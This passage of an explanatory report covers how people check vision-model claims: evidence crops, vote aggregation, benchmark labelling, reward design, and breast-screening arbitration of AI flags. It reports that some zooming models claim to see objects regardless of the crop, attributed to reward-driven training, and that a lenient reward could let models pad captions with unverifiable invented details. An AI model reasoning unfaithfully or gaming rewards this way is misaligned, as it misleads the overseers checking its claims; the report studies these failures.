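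When annotators miss details, the reference labels can be wrong. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Breast Cancer Nodal Metastasis Detection* describes a program that examines every patch of a slide. The researchers found micrometastases in two slides that the dataset listed as normal.

### Making the model mark its evidence

An annotation project can require the model to draw a box around the evidence for each claim, so that annotators don't have to search for it. The software then crops that region from the original file and shows it next to the claim. If the model reports a cat in the upstairs window, the annotator immediately sees the window at full size. This works whether the annotator would have missed the cat because the display shrank the image or because they were looking at the front door.

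Cropping works only if the box is in the right place. In *GAVEL*, Gao, Hashimoto and Saito (2026) tested a closely related skill. They gave models an image and a sentence about it, then asked them to explain any error in the sentence and draw a box around the part of the image that showed the error. Annotators had already written explanations and drawn boxes for about 5,600 sentences.

A model's box counted as correct if it overlapped enough with the annotator's, by the same measure as in ZoomGain. For two boxes of equal size, an overlap of 0.5 means one is shifted sideways by a third of its width. An overlap of 0.3 allows a shift of just over half.

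| Share of boxes counted as correct | Overlap of at least 0.3 | Overlap of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 34% | 17% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 31% | 23% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 15% | 12% |
| GAVEL's trained model | 43% | 30% |

The written explanations were better than the boxes. GPT-5's explanations scored 70 out of 100, although GPT-5 was also the judge. Most models drew boxes of about the right size, which means that many of the failures came from misplaced boxes. Training on annotators' boxes helped considerably, as the last row shows. Models newer than GPT-5 may also do better.

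With boxes this unreliable, an annotator who looks only inside the box will reject many true claims. It is safer for the annotator to accept the claim if the cat is in the crop, and otherwise to check the rest of the photograph before rejecting it.

GAVEL provides little evidence about faint details. Its test sentences come from HalDec-Bench, and annotators had already recognised the errors in them. Very few of the boxes cover fewer than 1,000 pixels, or roughly 32 by 32.

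#### Whether the answer depended on the crop

A model's answer may not depend on the box it drew, even when the box is in the right place. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, tested this with three models that zoom in while they reason. After a model asked for its first crop, the researchers gave it either one centred on the object in question or a random one without the object, then checked whether the model's next step described the crop correctly.

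| | Reported the object in a crop without it | Denied the object in a crop that showed it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 98.8% | 1.6% |
| PixelReasoner | 56.9% | 2.3% |
| CodeV | 0.7% | 87.9% |
| FaithTwI (the researchers' own model) | 2.2% | 8.7% |

DeepEyes, CodeV and PixelReasoner all used the crop tool on more than 94% of questions, but it improved their accuracy by 3 points at most and sometimes lowered it. DeepEyes reported seeing the object in question almost regardless of what the crop showed, and CodeV usually denied seeing it. In one example, DeepEyes and PixelReasoner received a random or black image instead of the crop, still reported seeing the object, and correctly answered "Mickey Mouse". Two small models gave the same answer to a V\* question without any image.

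Zhao and colleagues think the cause is training on questions that a model can answer without zooming, since a correct answer earns the reward either way. When they repeated DeepEyes' training, the model's accuracy without the tool rose from 72% to 83%. Over the same period, it went from reporting the object in 52% of crops that didn't contain it to reporting it in all of them.

FaithTwI's training questions were filtered to keep only those that the model, at its current stage of training, answered better with the correct crop. The training data also included photographs with the relevant region hidden, for which the right response was that the question could not be answered. The resulting model described 94.5% of the test crops correctly. It did less well with crops it chose itself. When those crops missed the object, it still reported the object in 18% of them.

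If the annotator can see the cat in the crop, the claim is true however the model arrived at it, so this matters mainly when the model reports a cat and the annotator sees only darkness. A model like DeepEyes would probably report a cat even if the crop showed a brick wall. Before giving the claim any weight, the annotator should replace the crop with one of another dark window and check whether the model still reports a cat.

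### Persuasion, lost context and missing pixels

Showing a claim beside a crop can also mislead the annotator. Someone who sees an enlarged grey smudge and reads "cat" may well see a cat, just as people relabelling COCO were more likely to choose a name for an object when the software suggested it. The mark can also make annotators stop searching too early, as the red circles did in the letter experiments, and readers in breast screening face similar marks from AI. One precaution is to show the crop and ask "What is in this window?" before revealing the claim. ZoomGain similarly has a model describe the crop in a separate session.

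A crop can also cut out context that the answer depends on, such as the word "NO" from a sign that reads "NO PARKING". ZoomGain has a model compare each crop with the full photograph to catch such cases, and it discards counting questions if some of the objects lie outside the crop. In the ImageNet photograph of a taxi, a crop of the car would have removed the bridge that led the experts to the answer. But context can also mislead, as it apparently did with the hockey logo, so an annotator should have both views. A larger screen helps show detail and context together. *Display performance and standards for primary digital pathology sign-out* recommends 4K monitors partly because pathologists can see fine detail on them without zooming in so far that they lose the surrounding tissue.

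Enlarging an image adds no detail that the camera or scanner did not record. Mercan and colleagues' viewer could magnify slides 60 times, but the scanner had captured them at 40 times, so zooming past 40 only made the same pixels bigger. Drew and colleagues note that zooming in on a pathology slide brings up stored detail that was not on the screen before, while zooming in on a chest X-ray magnifies what is already there. In *Detection of breast cancer lymph node metastases in frozen sections*, two experts compared slides from a cheap scanner and a better one. They attributed most of the differences between their readings to the cheap scanner's lower resolution, which they noticed mainly when they zoomed in.

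If the digits on the street sign are only 4 pixels tall in the original file, a crop enlarged four times shows the annotator 16-pixel blurs. A model that reads "40" there may be picking up a faint pattern, or it may be guessing a common speed limit. A photograph taken closer to the sign would settle what it says, but agreement from other models would not, because they may make the same guess from the same crop.

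## Several annotators: consensus, adjudication and what everyone missed

Even with a good crop, one annotator may miss or misread a detail, so many projects ask several people the same question and combine their answers. This corrects mistakes that differ from person to person, but not ones that everyone makes.

Most projects combine answers by majority vote. That suits questions of taste, such as which of two captions reads better, because the goal is to learn what most people prefer. But whether a cat is in a window doesn't depend on what most people think. If only one careful annotator in three finds the cat, a majority vote discards the correct answer.

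The mathematical case for voting goes back to the eighteenth-century philosopher Condorcet. *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* recounts his proof that a majority is almost always right if the voters are numerous, independent and not totally uninformed. Each voter also has to be right more often than wrong. UC Santa Barbara's *The (Extra) Eyes Have It* points out that adding voters can otherwise make the majority less accurate. Most annotators may well be wrong about faint details.

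### Looking for an object and judging a known spot

*The wisdom of crowds for visual search* (Juni and Eckstein, 2017) reports an experiment that tracked students' eyes as they decided whether a faint object was present, either at a known position or anywhere in the image. Voting can come close to the best possible result when everyone examines the same spot. In the search task, however, voting improved accuracy less than averaging the students' confidence did. The few who happened to look straight at the object were very sure of it, but a vote gives their answers the same weight as those of the rest, who saw nothing and answered "absent".

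In Kramer and Javorková's *Face matching as a majority* (2025), people judged whether two photographs showed the same person. Everyone saw the same two faces, and the majority's answer was the best guide in all three tests. The advantage of using confidence in searches may also be limited. In *Group Augmentation in Realistic Visual-Search Decisions via a Hybrid Brain-Computer Interface*, a method that estimated confidence from brain signals and reaction times clearly beat voting in groups of even size, where votes can tie, but only matched it in groups of five, seven or nine.

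Annotators who write a reference caption or mark every object have to search the image, so a vote is likely to remove real details that only a few of them noticed. Voting is safer when annotators check a specific claim, such as "there is a cat in the upstairs window", because they all look at the same window. It can still fail if the cat is too faint for most people to recognise even when they look straight at it.

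### Four ways to settle a disagreement

Suppose three annotators search photographs of dark windows for cats. Each finds a real cat 40% of the time and reports a cat in an empty window 5% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The project could record a cat if most of them report one, if any of them does, or if they agree on one after discussion. It could also show each annotator the others' marks, let them look again and then take a vote. For this last rule, suppose annotators who missed a real cat accept a colleague's correct mark 90% of the time, and annotators accept a colleague's mistaken mark 10% of the time.

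| Rule | Real cats recorded | Empty windows recorded as containing a cat |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator alone | 40% | 5% |
| Majority | 35% | 0.7% |
| Any single report | 78% | 14% |
| Discussion | 35–78% | 0.7–14% |
| Second look, then majority | 78% | 3% |

The majority finds fewer cats than one annotator working alone. Discussion works like a vote if the person who saw the cat always yields to the other two, and like accepting any single report if the others always yield. People can learn to do better than a fixed rule. In Juni and Eckstein's *Flexible human collective wisdom*, groups gradually stopped following the majority and began to follow any minority that confidently reported a signal. The groups that were better at this made more accurate decisions.

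A second look does well in this example because recognising a cat is much easier than finding one. But the result depends on annotators rejecting their colleagues' mistakes. If they accepted half of the mistaken marks instead of a tenth, they would record cats in 11% of the empty windows. This is a real risk, since suggested names affected COCO's relabellers.

#### The two readings of the LIDC scans

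*The Lung Image Database Consortium (LIDC) and Image Database Resource Initiative (IDRI)* (Armato, McLennan and colleagues, 2011) describes the best-known collection built with a second look, a set of 1,018 chest CT scans. Four experienced radiologists read each scan twice. They first worked alone, marking nodules of at least 3 millimetres, smaller nodules, and other abnormalities of at least 3 millimetres. Each then reviewed their own marks alongside the other three radiologists' anonymous marks and gave a final opinion. The aim was to find as many of the nodules as possible without forcing the radiologists to agree.

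The four radiologists often disagreed. In total, 2,669 lesions were marked by at least one radiologist as nodules of 3 millimetres or more, but only 928 of them (34.7%) were marked that way by all four. Some of the disagreement must have been about size, or about whether an abnormality counted as a nodule. Anyone who uses the collection still has to choose a rule for which lesions to count. If a program found all 2,669 lesions and the answer key contained only the unanimous ones, 65% of its findings would count as false alarms.

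Because the collection keeps each radiologist's opinion, not just the result of a vote, a later researcher can change the rule for combining the opinions. The labels are still opinions about the same scans, though. A second look can recover a nodule that one radiologist found and three missed, but not one that all four missed, because there is no mark to review.

### Estimating each annotator's reliability

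Some annotators are more careful than others, and a simple vote ignores this. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate each annotator's error rates without knowing any of the correct answers. Applied to cats in windows, it has four steps:

1. Give each window a provisional probability of containing a cat, equal to the share of annotators who reported one.
2. Treat these probabilities as correct, and use them to calculate each annotator's sensitivity and specificity and the overall share of windows with a cat.
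3. Use those rates to recalculate the probability for each window.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

Step 3 starts from the overall odds of a cat. For each annotator who reported one, it multiplies the odds by sensitivity / (1 − specificity). For each who didn't, it multiplies them by (1 − sensitivity) / specificity.

Suppose 20% of windows contain a cat, so the odds start at 0.25. Anna has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, while Ben and Carla each have a sensitivity of 30% and a specificity of 95%. If only Anna reports a cat, the odds become 0.25 × 90 × 0.74 × 0.74, or about 12 to 1, which is a probability of 92%. The result goes against the majority because Anna rarely reports a cat that isn't there and the other two often miss real ones. If only Ben reports a cat, the probability is about 10%.

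#### When two annotators share a blind spot

The method assumes that annotators make their mistakes independently. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 windows contain an obvious cat, 100 contain a faint one and 800 are empty. Anna finds all 200 cats. Ben and Carla find every obvious cat but none of the faint ones, and nobody reports a cat that isn't there.

Each faint cat starts with a probability of 33%, because one annotator in three reported it. On these figures, Ben and Carla seem to have missed few cats and Anna seems to have raised many false alarms, so the next round lowers the probability to 11%. The round after that lowers it to 1%, and it soon reaches almost zero. In the end, the method rates Ben and Carla as perfect and gives Anna a specificity of 89%, although she made no mistakes. Adding more annotators like Ben and Carla would strengthen the wrong answer.

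A little independent confirmation can help, but it is not enough on its own. If the project confirmed ten of the faint cats and fixed their labels, the method would still give each of the other 90 about a 1% probability of being a cat, because Ben and Carla do so well on the obvious cats. The project would also have to estimate separate error rates for dark windows. The ten confirmed cats would then show that "no cat" from Ben or Carla gives no information in a dark window, and the method would rely on Anna's labels there.

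### Estimating how much nobody found

Ecologists use a method called capture-recapture to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, mark them, release them, and see what share of a second catch already has a mark. An annotation project can use two annotators' lists of objects in the same way.

Suppose annotator A finds 60 objects, B finds 50, and 40 are on both lists. A found 40 of B's 50 objects, which suggests that A finds 80% of everything. A's 60 objects should then be 80% of the total, so the total is

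60 × 50 / 40 = 75.

Together the two found 60 + 50 − 40 = 70 different objects, so they both missed an estimated 5.

Suppose there are also 25 objects too faint for either annotator to see, which brings the true total to 100. A still finds 60, B still finds 50, and 40 are still on both lists, so the estimate stays at 75. But 30 objects are now on neither list, not 5, and A's sensitivity is 60%, not 80%. A third annotator with the same eyesight wouldn't reveal the error.

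The estimate can be badly wrong even if every object can be seen. Suppose each of two annotators finds 90% of 50 easy objects but only 20% of 50 hard ones. On average, each finds 55 objects, with 42.5 on both lists, so the estimate is about 71 instead of 100. The lists overlap mostly because both annotators find the easy objects, which makes them look more thorough than they are. The repeatable misses in the laboratory searches suggest that this is common.

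The result is therefore best read as a minimum, provided the lists contain few false reports, because an invented object on only one list raises the estimate. The annotators also have to work separately. If B sees A's marks first, the lists will overlap more and the estimate will fall, so a project that includes a second look should use the marks made before it.

### How two current benchmarks reach their labels

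For HalDec-Bench, Saito and colleagues combined annotators' votes with their own review. They tested five annotators on 100 images and dropped those who fell short. The rest each labelled 1,000 to 2,000 images, and the researchers checked their work about every 200 images. Trusted annotators' votes counted for more. If one trusted annotator or any two annotators marked a sentence as incorrect, the researchers reviewed it themselves, because hallucinations are harder to label reliably than correct sentences.

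This procedure should catch many false rejections, since a hasty "incorrect" label leads to another look at the image. It is less effective against false acceptances, because a false sentence that nobody challenges may never reach the researchers.

The researchers' spot check found 97% of labels correct, but the error rate could be much higher among alleged hallucinations. Only 16% of the benchmark's sentences are labelled "incorrect", so if every wrong label were a false rejection, about 19% of the alleged hallucinations would be true statements. For GPT-5, with only 6.5% of its sentences labelled incorrect, the share could be nearly half at the same error rate. The real shares are probably much lower, because the researchers reviewed the rejections most closely, but they can't be calculated from overall accuracy alone.

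#### Agreement among three models

Wei, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *PerceptionRubrics*, used AI for most of the work. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Seed 1.8 each described an image. The models then compared the descriptions with the image, ranked them and wrote improved versions, for up to two rounds. The researchers kept an image only if all three models chose the same description, which people then checked and corrected. The benchmark contains 1,038 images.

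Discarding disagreements saves work and removes many bad labels, but it also removes the images in which one annotator may have noticed something the others missed. The three annotators in the table above would agree on only 28% of the windows with cats, so a project that required unanimity would discard the other 72%. Of the windows with cats that it kept, 77% would be labelled "no cat" because all three annotators had missed the cat.

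The reliability of a large majority has to be measured for each task. In *The relationship between crowd majority and accuracy for binary decisions*, Lee and Lee (2017) compared the size of the majority with its accuracy in nine sets of yes/no questions and found that the relationship took many different forms.

Models' mistakes only partly overlap, which is a reason to use several. When Saito and colleagues averaged the scores of two hallucination detectors, Llama 4 and GPT-5 mini, the average beat the better detector on seven of eight captioning models. But agreement may mean little when all the detectors find the same errors hard to spot. Gemini 3 Pro told correct from incorrect sentences with an AUC of 0.76 to 0.87 on other models' captions, but only 0.54 on its own, barely better than guessing. GPT-5 reached 0.60 on Gemini's captions, and no detector did much better. If GPT-5.2 has the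 same weakness, its agreement with Gemini on one of Gemini's own captions is weak evidence that the caption is right.

#### Checking 770 words at a time

People had to check descriptions that averaged 770 words, the longest of which had more than 3,400. Wei and colleagues report that the drafts needed little rewriting because they were so good, which made it hard to stay vigilant. In the laboratory searches, people missed more targets when targets were rare, which may explain this difficulty.

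The hardest errors were in blurred, shadowed or partly hidden areas. One description identified the dust behind a racing car's wheels as bodywork. Another placed a pig outside its pen when it was standing in the doorway. In dark areas, models sometimes described specific objects that were not there.

The annotators could zoom in. If they recognised an object, they described it explicitly, and if they didn't, they deleted it rather than writing something vague such as "a blurry object". This keeps guesses out of the reference, but leaves no record of whether an annotator saw that the object was absent or couldn't make it out.

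That loss can affect the scoring. A model wrote some of the benchmark's rules by comparing the finished description with other models' captions and looking for common errors, including mentions of objects that weren't in the description. Its instructions suggest rules of the form "The response must NOT mention" a certain object. If an annotator had deleted a faint cat as unclear and several models had correctly reported it, a rule could forbid mentioning the cat. People refined the rules afterwards, but they may not have been able to see the cat either.

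### The case for "cannot tell"

A form that offers only "true" and "false" loses useful information when an annotator cannot make out a detail. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (Oh, Park and colleagues, October 2026) shows how often this might happen. It compared sets of AI-written captions meant for training image generators. Seven unpaid volunteers judged claims from four sets of captions for web photographs, without knowing which set a claim came from. They could answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain", or say that the claim was not about anything visible.

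| Captions | Judgements | "Yes" | "Uncertain" | "No" | "No" and "uncertain" together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The researchers' own | 111 | 78.4% | 19.8% | 0% | 19.8% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 47 | 70.2% | 21.3% | 4.3% | 25.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 20 | 70.0% | 25.0% | 5.0% | 30.0% |
| PixelProse | 39 | 59.0% | 23.1% | 15.4% | 38.5% |

The researchers' own captions have a hallucination rate of 0% if "uncertain" answers don't count as errors and about 20% if they do. The samples are small, and some claims received two judgements, so the exact percentages matter less than the size of this gap. Some doubts weren't about faint details. Seven of the 24 answers other than "yes" for these captions concerned lighting, where people may be unsure what a word means even if they can see everything.

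Two AI judges had the same "uncertain" option but, going by the published totals, chose it for only about 1% and 3% of the claims in the researchers' captions. The volunteers judged a different mix of claims, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Oh and colleagues also found that each AI judge agreed with people about 84–85% of the time. That figure covers only 43 claims on which people had reached a clear answer, so it is weak evidence of how the judges handle claims that people found uncertain.

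The main practical objection to a "cannot tell" option is that annotators may use it to avoid effort. Researchers can check for this by including claims that a careful person can settle and seeing who still answers "cannot tell". They should also ask annotators for the reason, because a sharper image could settle a claim about a tiny object but not one about a smell. HalDec-Bench's "unknown" covers both.

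#### What a reward could do with the answer

Return to the annotators who accept 60% of true claims about fine details and 10% of false ones. At +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, they taught the model to mention only details it was more than 80% sure of. Now let these annotators answer "cannot tell", and suppose they do so for the 40% of true claims they used to reject and for 40% of false claims. They still reject the other 50% of false claims. If "cannot tell" earns 0, a claim with probability p of being true earns on average

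0.6p + (0.1 − 0.5)(1 − p) = p − 0.4.

The model now gains by mentioning any detail to which it assigns a probability above 40%. This threshold is slightly too low, since it would be 50% with perfect annotators. Treating "cannot tell" as a rejection, as Gunjal and colleagues did with "unsure", would raise it back to 80%.

A reward of 0 for "cannot tell" claims doesn't penalize a model for inventing details that annotators can never check, so captions could fill up with invented details, such as text on unreadable signs or cats in dark windows. A project could counter this by seeking independent confirmation for a random sample of these claims. If it checks 5% of them and gives +1 for a true claim and −1 for a false one, each "cannot tell" claim has an expected reward of 0.05 × (2p − 1), where p is the probability that the claim is true. This is positive only if the claim is more likely true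 than false. The incentive is weak, but the project can strengthen it by using larger rewards and penalties for checked claims.

For ordinary photographs from the web, a project can arrange for confirmation in advance by starting with very large photographs, giving shrunken copies to both the model and the annotators, and keeping the originals. If the annotators cannot tell whether the number on a sign in the small copy is 40, someone can check the original.

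## Breast-screening studies in which people rule on the AI's flags

In breast screening, a later diagnosis often shows whether an AI's flag was correct, so researchers can count how many correct flags people overruled and how many false alarms they stopped. When an annotator rejects a claim about an ordinary photograph, usually nobody finds out whether the claim was true. This makes screening the best-measured case of people supervising a model that may detect more than they do.

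Many European programmes use double reading, in which two trained readers judge every mammogram. If they disagree about whether to call the woman back for more tests, other readers or a panel decide, in a step called arbitration. Some centres also arbitrate cases that both readers want to call back. Arbitration is mainly meant to reduce needless recalls, because most women called back don't have cancer and the tests can include a biopsy.

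An AI can replace one of the two readers. The arbitrators then accept or reject its flags, as an annotator would.

### How arbitration removed most of the AI's lead

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) tested this arrangement in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, using the Google system whose unaided results were described earlier. They analysed mammograms, mostly from 2016, of 45,602 women at two London screening centres and counted every cancer diagnosed within 39 months. One arm used two human readers' original decisions, while the other replaced the second reader's decision with the AI's.

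Twenty-two readers from the two centres, working in pairs, then arbitrated 8,732 cases from both arms. They saw the mammograms, any images from the previous screening round, and notes of the human readers' opinions. In the AI arm they also saw boxes around the areas the AI had found suspicious, but no suspicion scores. Their rulings did not affect anyone's care.

The table shows the results. Before arbitration, a woman counts as flagged if either of her two readers flagged her.

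| | Two humans, before | Two humans, after | Human and AI, before | Human and AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at the original screening (352) | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Interval cancers (136) | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Cancers found at the next screening (235) | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| Specificity | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

When the AI was the second reader, the flags covered 44 of the 136 interval cancers, compared with 21 when both readers were human. After arbitration, 12 and 8 remained. Counting all cancers, the AI arm ended with about 356 and the human arm with about 347, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Warren and colleagues estimate that the AI cut reading time by about 40%, even though arbitrations rose by half. But it did not lead to earlier detection, because the arbitrators rejected most of the extra early cancers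 it had flagged.

The arbitrators also dismissed many false alarms. The published percentages imply that about 5,300 women without cancer had a flag in the AI arm before arbitration and about 1,400 still had one afterwards, so the arbitrators spared about 3,900 women a needless screening recall. But they also dismissed the flags on about 117 cancers. Only about 3% of the women they overruled had cancer, so their decisions probably seemed very accurate to them. The AI had flagged 93 of the 117 cancers, and only the first human reader had flagged the rest.

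### Whether the readers could tell right flags from wrong ones

Comparing how often the arbitrators overruled the AI when it was right and when it was wrong is more informative about their ability to recognise cancer than the share of cancers among the overruled cases. That share could be low simply because there were few cancers to begin with. The number of flags in the first two rows below is calculated from the published percentages.

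| Women the AI flagged | Flags | Overruled |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer found at the original screening | about 332 | 13 (4%) |
| Cancer found later | about 105 | 80 (76%) |
| No cancer found within 39 months | 3,124 | 2,307 (74%) |

The arbitrators upheld nearly all the flags on cancers that people had found at the time. For cancers that surfaced later, they overruled the AI as often as they did for women who had no cancer. J, as defined earlier for training signals, is therefore about 1 − 0.26 − 0.76, or roughly zero. A model trained on these rulings would learn nothing about the later cancers, where it might have an advantage over people.

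Distrust of the AI may not be the main reason, because arbitrators seem to have had the same difficulty when the flag came from a colleague. In the two-human arm, they removed about 59% of the flagged women whose cancer was found later and about 60% of those without cancer, though the first figure is based on only 51 women.

*How AI can improve breast cancer detection in the UK* (Matias and Shetty, 2026), a Google article about the results, says that specialists "occasionally overruled" cancers the AI had detected, and calls for research on building specialists' trust in the AI's ability to catch subtle cancers. More trust would have led specialists to accept some of those correct flags. But if they cannot tell correct flags from false ones, trust alone will lead them to accept more of both.

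### What a reader could reasonably have done

For 84 of the 93 overruled cancers, experts had marked where the cancer was or would later appear. Warren and colleagues compared those places with the AI's boxes:

- In 36 women, the AI had not marked the cancer at all. A reader who looked inside the box and saw nothing suspicious was right about that part of the image, although the woman had cancer elsewhere.
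- In 20, the AI had marked the cancer but also at least one other place.
- In 4 women with more than one cancer, it had marked one correctly and missed another.
- In 24, it had marked the cancer and nothing else.

The last group contains the clearest false rejections, but how many of these cancers a careful reader could have seen is uncertain, because the reviews by Subelack et al. and Moshina et al. found no visible sign of many interval cancers.

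Readers sometimes had images from the previous screening round, which the AI did not use. A spot that has not changed since the last round is usually reassuring, so these images may have persuaded some readers to overrule a correct flag. About 75% of the 93 women had earlier images, compared with 51% of all the women arbitrated in the AI arm. False boxes probably contributed too, since the overruled cancer cases had an average of 1.27 each, against 0.52 for all women with cancer.

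If the arbitrators had accepted every AI flag, they would have called back 93 more women with cancer and 2,307 more without, or about 25 healthy women for each extra cancer. After normal arbitration, the ratio was about 4 to 1. Some of the 93 cancers were probably too small to find at that stage even with more tests, and if the AI's box was in the wrong place, tests aimed at it might have missed others. When the choice was between calling a woman back and sending her home for three years, it was defensible to overrule a flag on an area that looked normal.

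Warren and colleagues suggest a better option that the study didn't offer: some women could have extra imaging or an earlier follow-up. This is the screening equivalent of answering "cannot tell" and then seeking independent confirmation. They also suggest sending the AI's most confident flags to screening recall without arbitration. Showing the readers how confident the AI was, and whether it had found a lump or calcium deposits, might also help. Of the 21 readers who answered a survey afterwards, 15 said they "somewhat trusted" the AI, the second-lowest of five options, and 12 complained that it flagged too many calcium deposits. They had prepared with a ten-minute video and 100 practice cases, and only one had used AI before.

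### Asking the reader before showing the flag

A reader who sees the AI's boxes from the start may search less carefully elsewhere, as people did in the laboratory when a circle marked the wrong letter. Several screening programmes avoid this by recording the reader's decision before showing the boxes.

In Germany's PRAIM study, 119 radiologists at 12 sites used software with a "safety net". The radiologist reads the mammogram without seeing any suspicious marks. If the radiologist passes it as clear but the AI rates it highly suspicious, an alert appears with the area marked, and the radiologist has to accept or reject it. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, report what happened among 260,739 women:

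| Stage | Women |
|---|---|
| The AI triggered an alert | 3,959 |
| The software showed it to a radiologist | 2,233 |
| The radiologist accepted it | 1,077 |
| A panel called the woman back | 541 |
| Doctors diagnosed cancer | 204 |

In most of the 1,726 cases where the alert stayed hidden, the radiologist had presumably already found the mammogram suspicious. Radiologists accepted 48% of the alerts they saw. Of the women called back after an accepted alert, 38% had cancer, compared with about 15% of all women called back in the AI group.

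After statistical adjustment, radiologists with AI support found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 for those without it, and called back slightly fewer women. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI viewer, so this was not a randomised trial. The adjustment relied on the AI's own prediction and on which radiologists read the case. The second radiologist may have flagged some of the 204 cancers anyway, so they cannot all be counted as extra.

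Two other projects used the AI only after both human readers had given their opinions. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023) describes a rollout at four Hungarian sites, where another radiologist reviewed the AI's flags on women whom double reading had cleared. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) describes a German project with 15,356 women, in which every mammogram with the AI's top score went to the same panel that discussed the radiologists' own suspicions.

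| | Flags reviewed | Women called back | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRAIM, after one reader had passed the case | 2,233 | 541 | 204 |
| Hungary, after both readers had cleared the woman | 2,210 | 70 | 24 |
| German third-reader project, after neither reader had flagged the case | 861 | 149 | 10 |

PRAIM's flags led to the detection of about 9 cancers for every 100 reviewed, compared with roughly 1 in each of the other studies. One reason for the difference is that a second human had not yet removed the easier cases. Another is that only 1.5% of examinations triggered PRAIM's alert, while the Hungarian AI flagged 7% to 11%.

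The Hungarian arbitrators rejected 97% of the flags they reviewed. In a simulation by Ng and colleagues, a stricter threshold would have cut the flags from 2,210 to 731 and still included 21 of the 24 cancers.

The German panel called women back much more readily than the Hungarian arbitrators did. It called back 17% of the women whom only the AI had flagged. Of the women called back, 7% had cancer, compared with 34% in Hungary. We can't tell from these totals which group ruled better, because they leave out any cancers among the flags that people rejected. The Hungarian arbitrators may have judged more accurately, or they may have dismissed more women who had cancer.

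In all three arrangements, the AI could add a suspicion but not cancel one. This is valuable because the AI can also miss cancers. In the third-reader project, it gave 13 of the 115 cancers less than the top score, and four of those 13 were triple-negative, an aggressive type. The nine invasive cancers that only the AI flagged were all of a less aggressive type. Lehnen and colleagues calculate that replacing one of the two radiologists with the AI would have gained its ten cancers but lost four or five others.

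### Correct marks that readers dismissed

Readers were rejecting correct computer marks long before the present systems. In *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* (Gilbert, Astley and colleagues, 2008), eight readers in Britain first judged each mammogram unaided, then looked again with marks from older detection software. The software correctly marked 119 cancers, but the readers still did not recall 22 of those women (18%).

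The software also marked 64% of the mammograms from women without cancer, so a reader who acted on every mark would have called back nearly two thirds of healthy women. The readers called back 7% of the healthy women with marked mammograms and 2% of those with unmarked ones. Larger marks, which meant the software was more confident, led readers to call back more women.

Marks can be useful even when radiologists reject most of them. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, a review of screening technology, cites a study in which radiologists rejected 97.4% of the marks but found 19.5% more cancers. *Radiologists prove hasty in dismissing breast CAD*, published in Diagnostic Imaging, describes a Chicago experiment with about two false marks per case. Radiologists correctly ignored most of the false marks, and their sensitivity rose from 58% to 64%. The researcher who presented the work thought sensitivity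 would have risen further if the radiologists had followed the correct marks more often.

Current systems make far fewer false marks than older software. The Google system averaged 0.12 per woman without cancer, while an earlier British study of older software, cited by Warren and colleagues, found 1.59 per case. But the arbitrators in London still rejected most of the Google system's correct flags on cancers that were diagnosed later. Readers may need to see fewer false marks before they take a correct one seriously, but this does not make a faint cancer visible to them.

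#### Does it matter that the mark came from an AI?

In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) had four radiologists in France review mammograms of 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Either an AI or another radiologist had already marked the mammograms, and all the marks looked alike. For a random half of the cases, the reviewers knew whether a person or the AI had made the marks.

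The reviewers had about twice the odds of correcting a wrong first opinion if it came from the AI. Telling them the source also made them more careful, raising the share of errors they corrected from 13.6% to 19.1%. An annotation tool could easily label which claims come from the model.

The reviewers also dismissed 13 correct marks by the AI. Judging by the published totals, they dismissed none of the radiologists' correct marks. They may have been prejudiced against the AI, but the radiologists' correct marks may also have been easier to confirm, because each was on something a radiologist had been able to see.

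Even with extra scrutiny, the reviewers corrected only 9 of the AI's 42 false alarms about harmless lumps. More than a third of the women in this set had cancer, so the reviewers had good reason to believe the AI's marks. They would probably accept fewer of them in real screening.

### Deferring when the AI finds nothing

A missing mark can also mislead people. Ciatto, Rosselli Del Turco and colleagues (2003), in *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, had 19 radiologists read 120 mammograms, first alone and then, one or two weeks later, with printouts of the computer's marks. Thirty-one of the women had developed interval cancers, and the computer left 16 of these cancers unmarked, which gave 304 readings of unmarked cancers (16 cancers, 19 radiologists). The radiologists reported suspecting cancer in 77 of these readings when they read alone, but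 in only 31 when they had the printouts.

The main result of that study, that the computer raised the number of successful readings from 190 to 248 out of 589, leaves out the loss. The researchers counted only suspicions that the marks added, because radiologists are not supposed to drop a suspicion when the computer has no mark there. If the 46 lost readings had counted too, the total would have been no more than 202, an improvement of no more than 12. The instruction to ignore missing marks was sensible, but the radiologists evidently didn't follow it.

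A more recent experiment with modern AI had a similar result. In Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, three Swedish radiologists read 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, first without AI and then, at least six weeks later, with the AI's score and marks on the screen. With the AI, they missed 39 cancers they had found without it and found 16 they had previously missed. Sensitivity fell from 81% to 75%, while specificity rose from 67% to 86%.

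When radiologists changed their assessment after seeing the AI's output, they nearly always moved towards "no cancer". In the first reading position, they dropped a suspicion 66 times and added one twice. In the second, they dropped 102 and added 4. Of the 168 dropped suspicions, 57 were correct. Almost all the changes concerned borderline findings, and wrong changes were more common for subtle signs, such as tissue distortion, than for calcium deposits.

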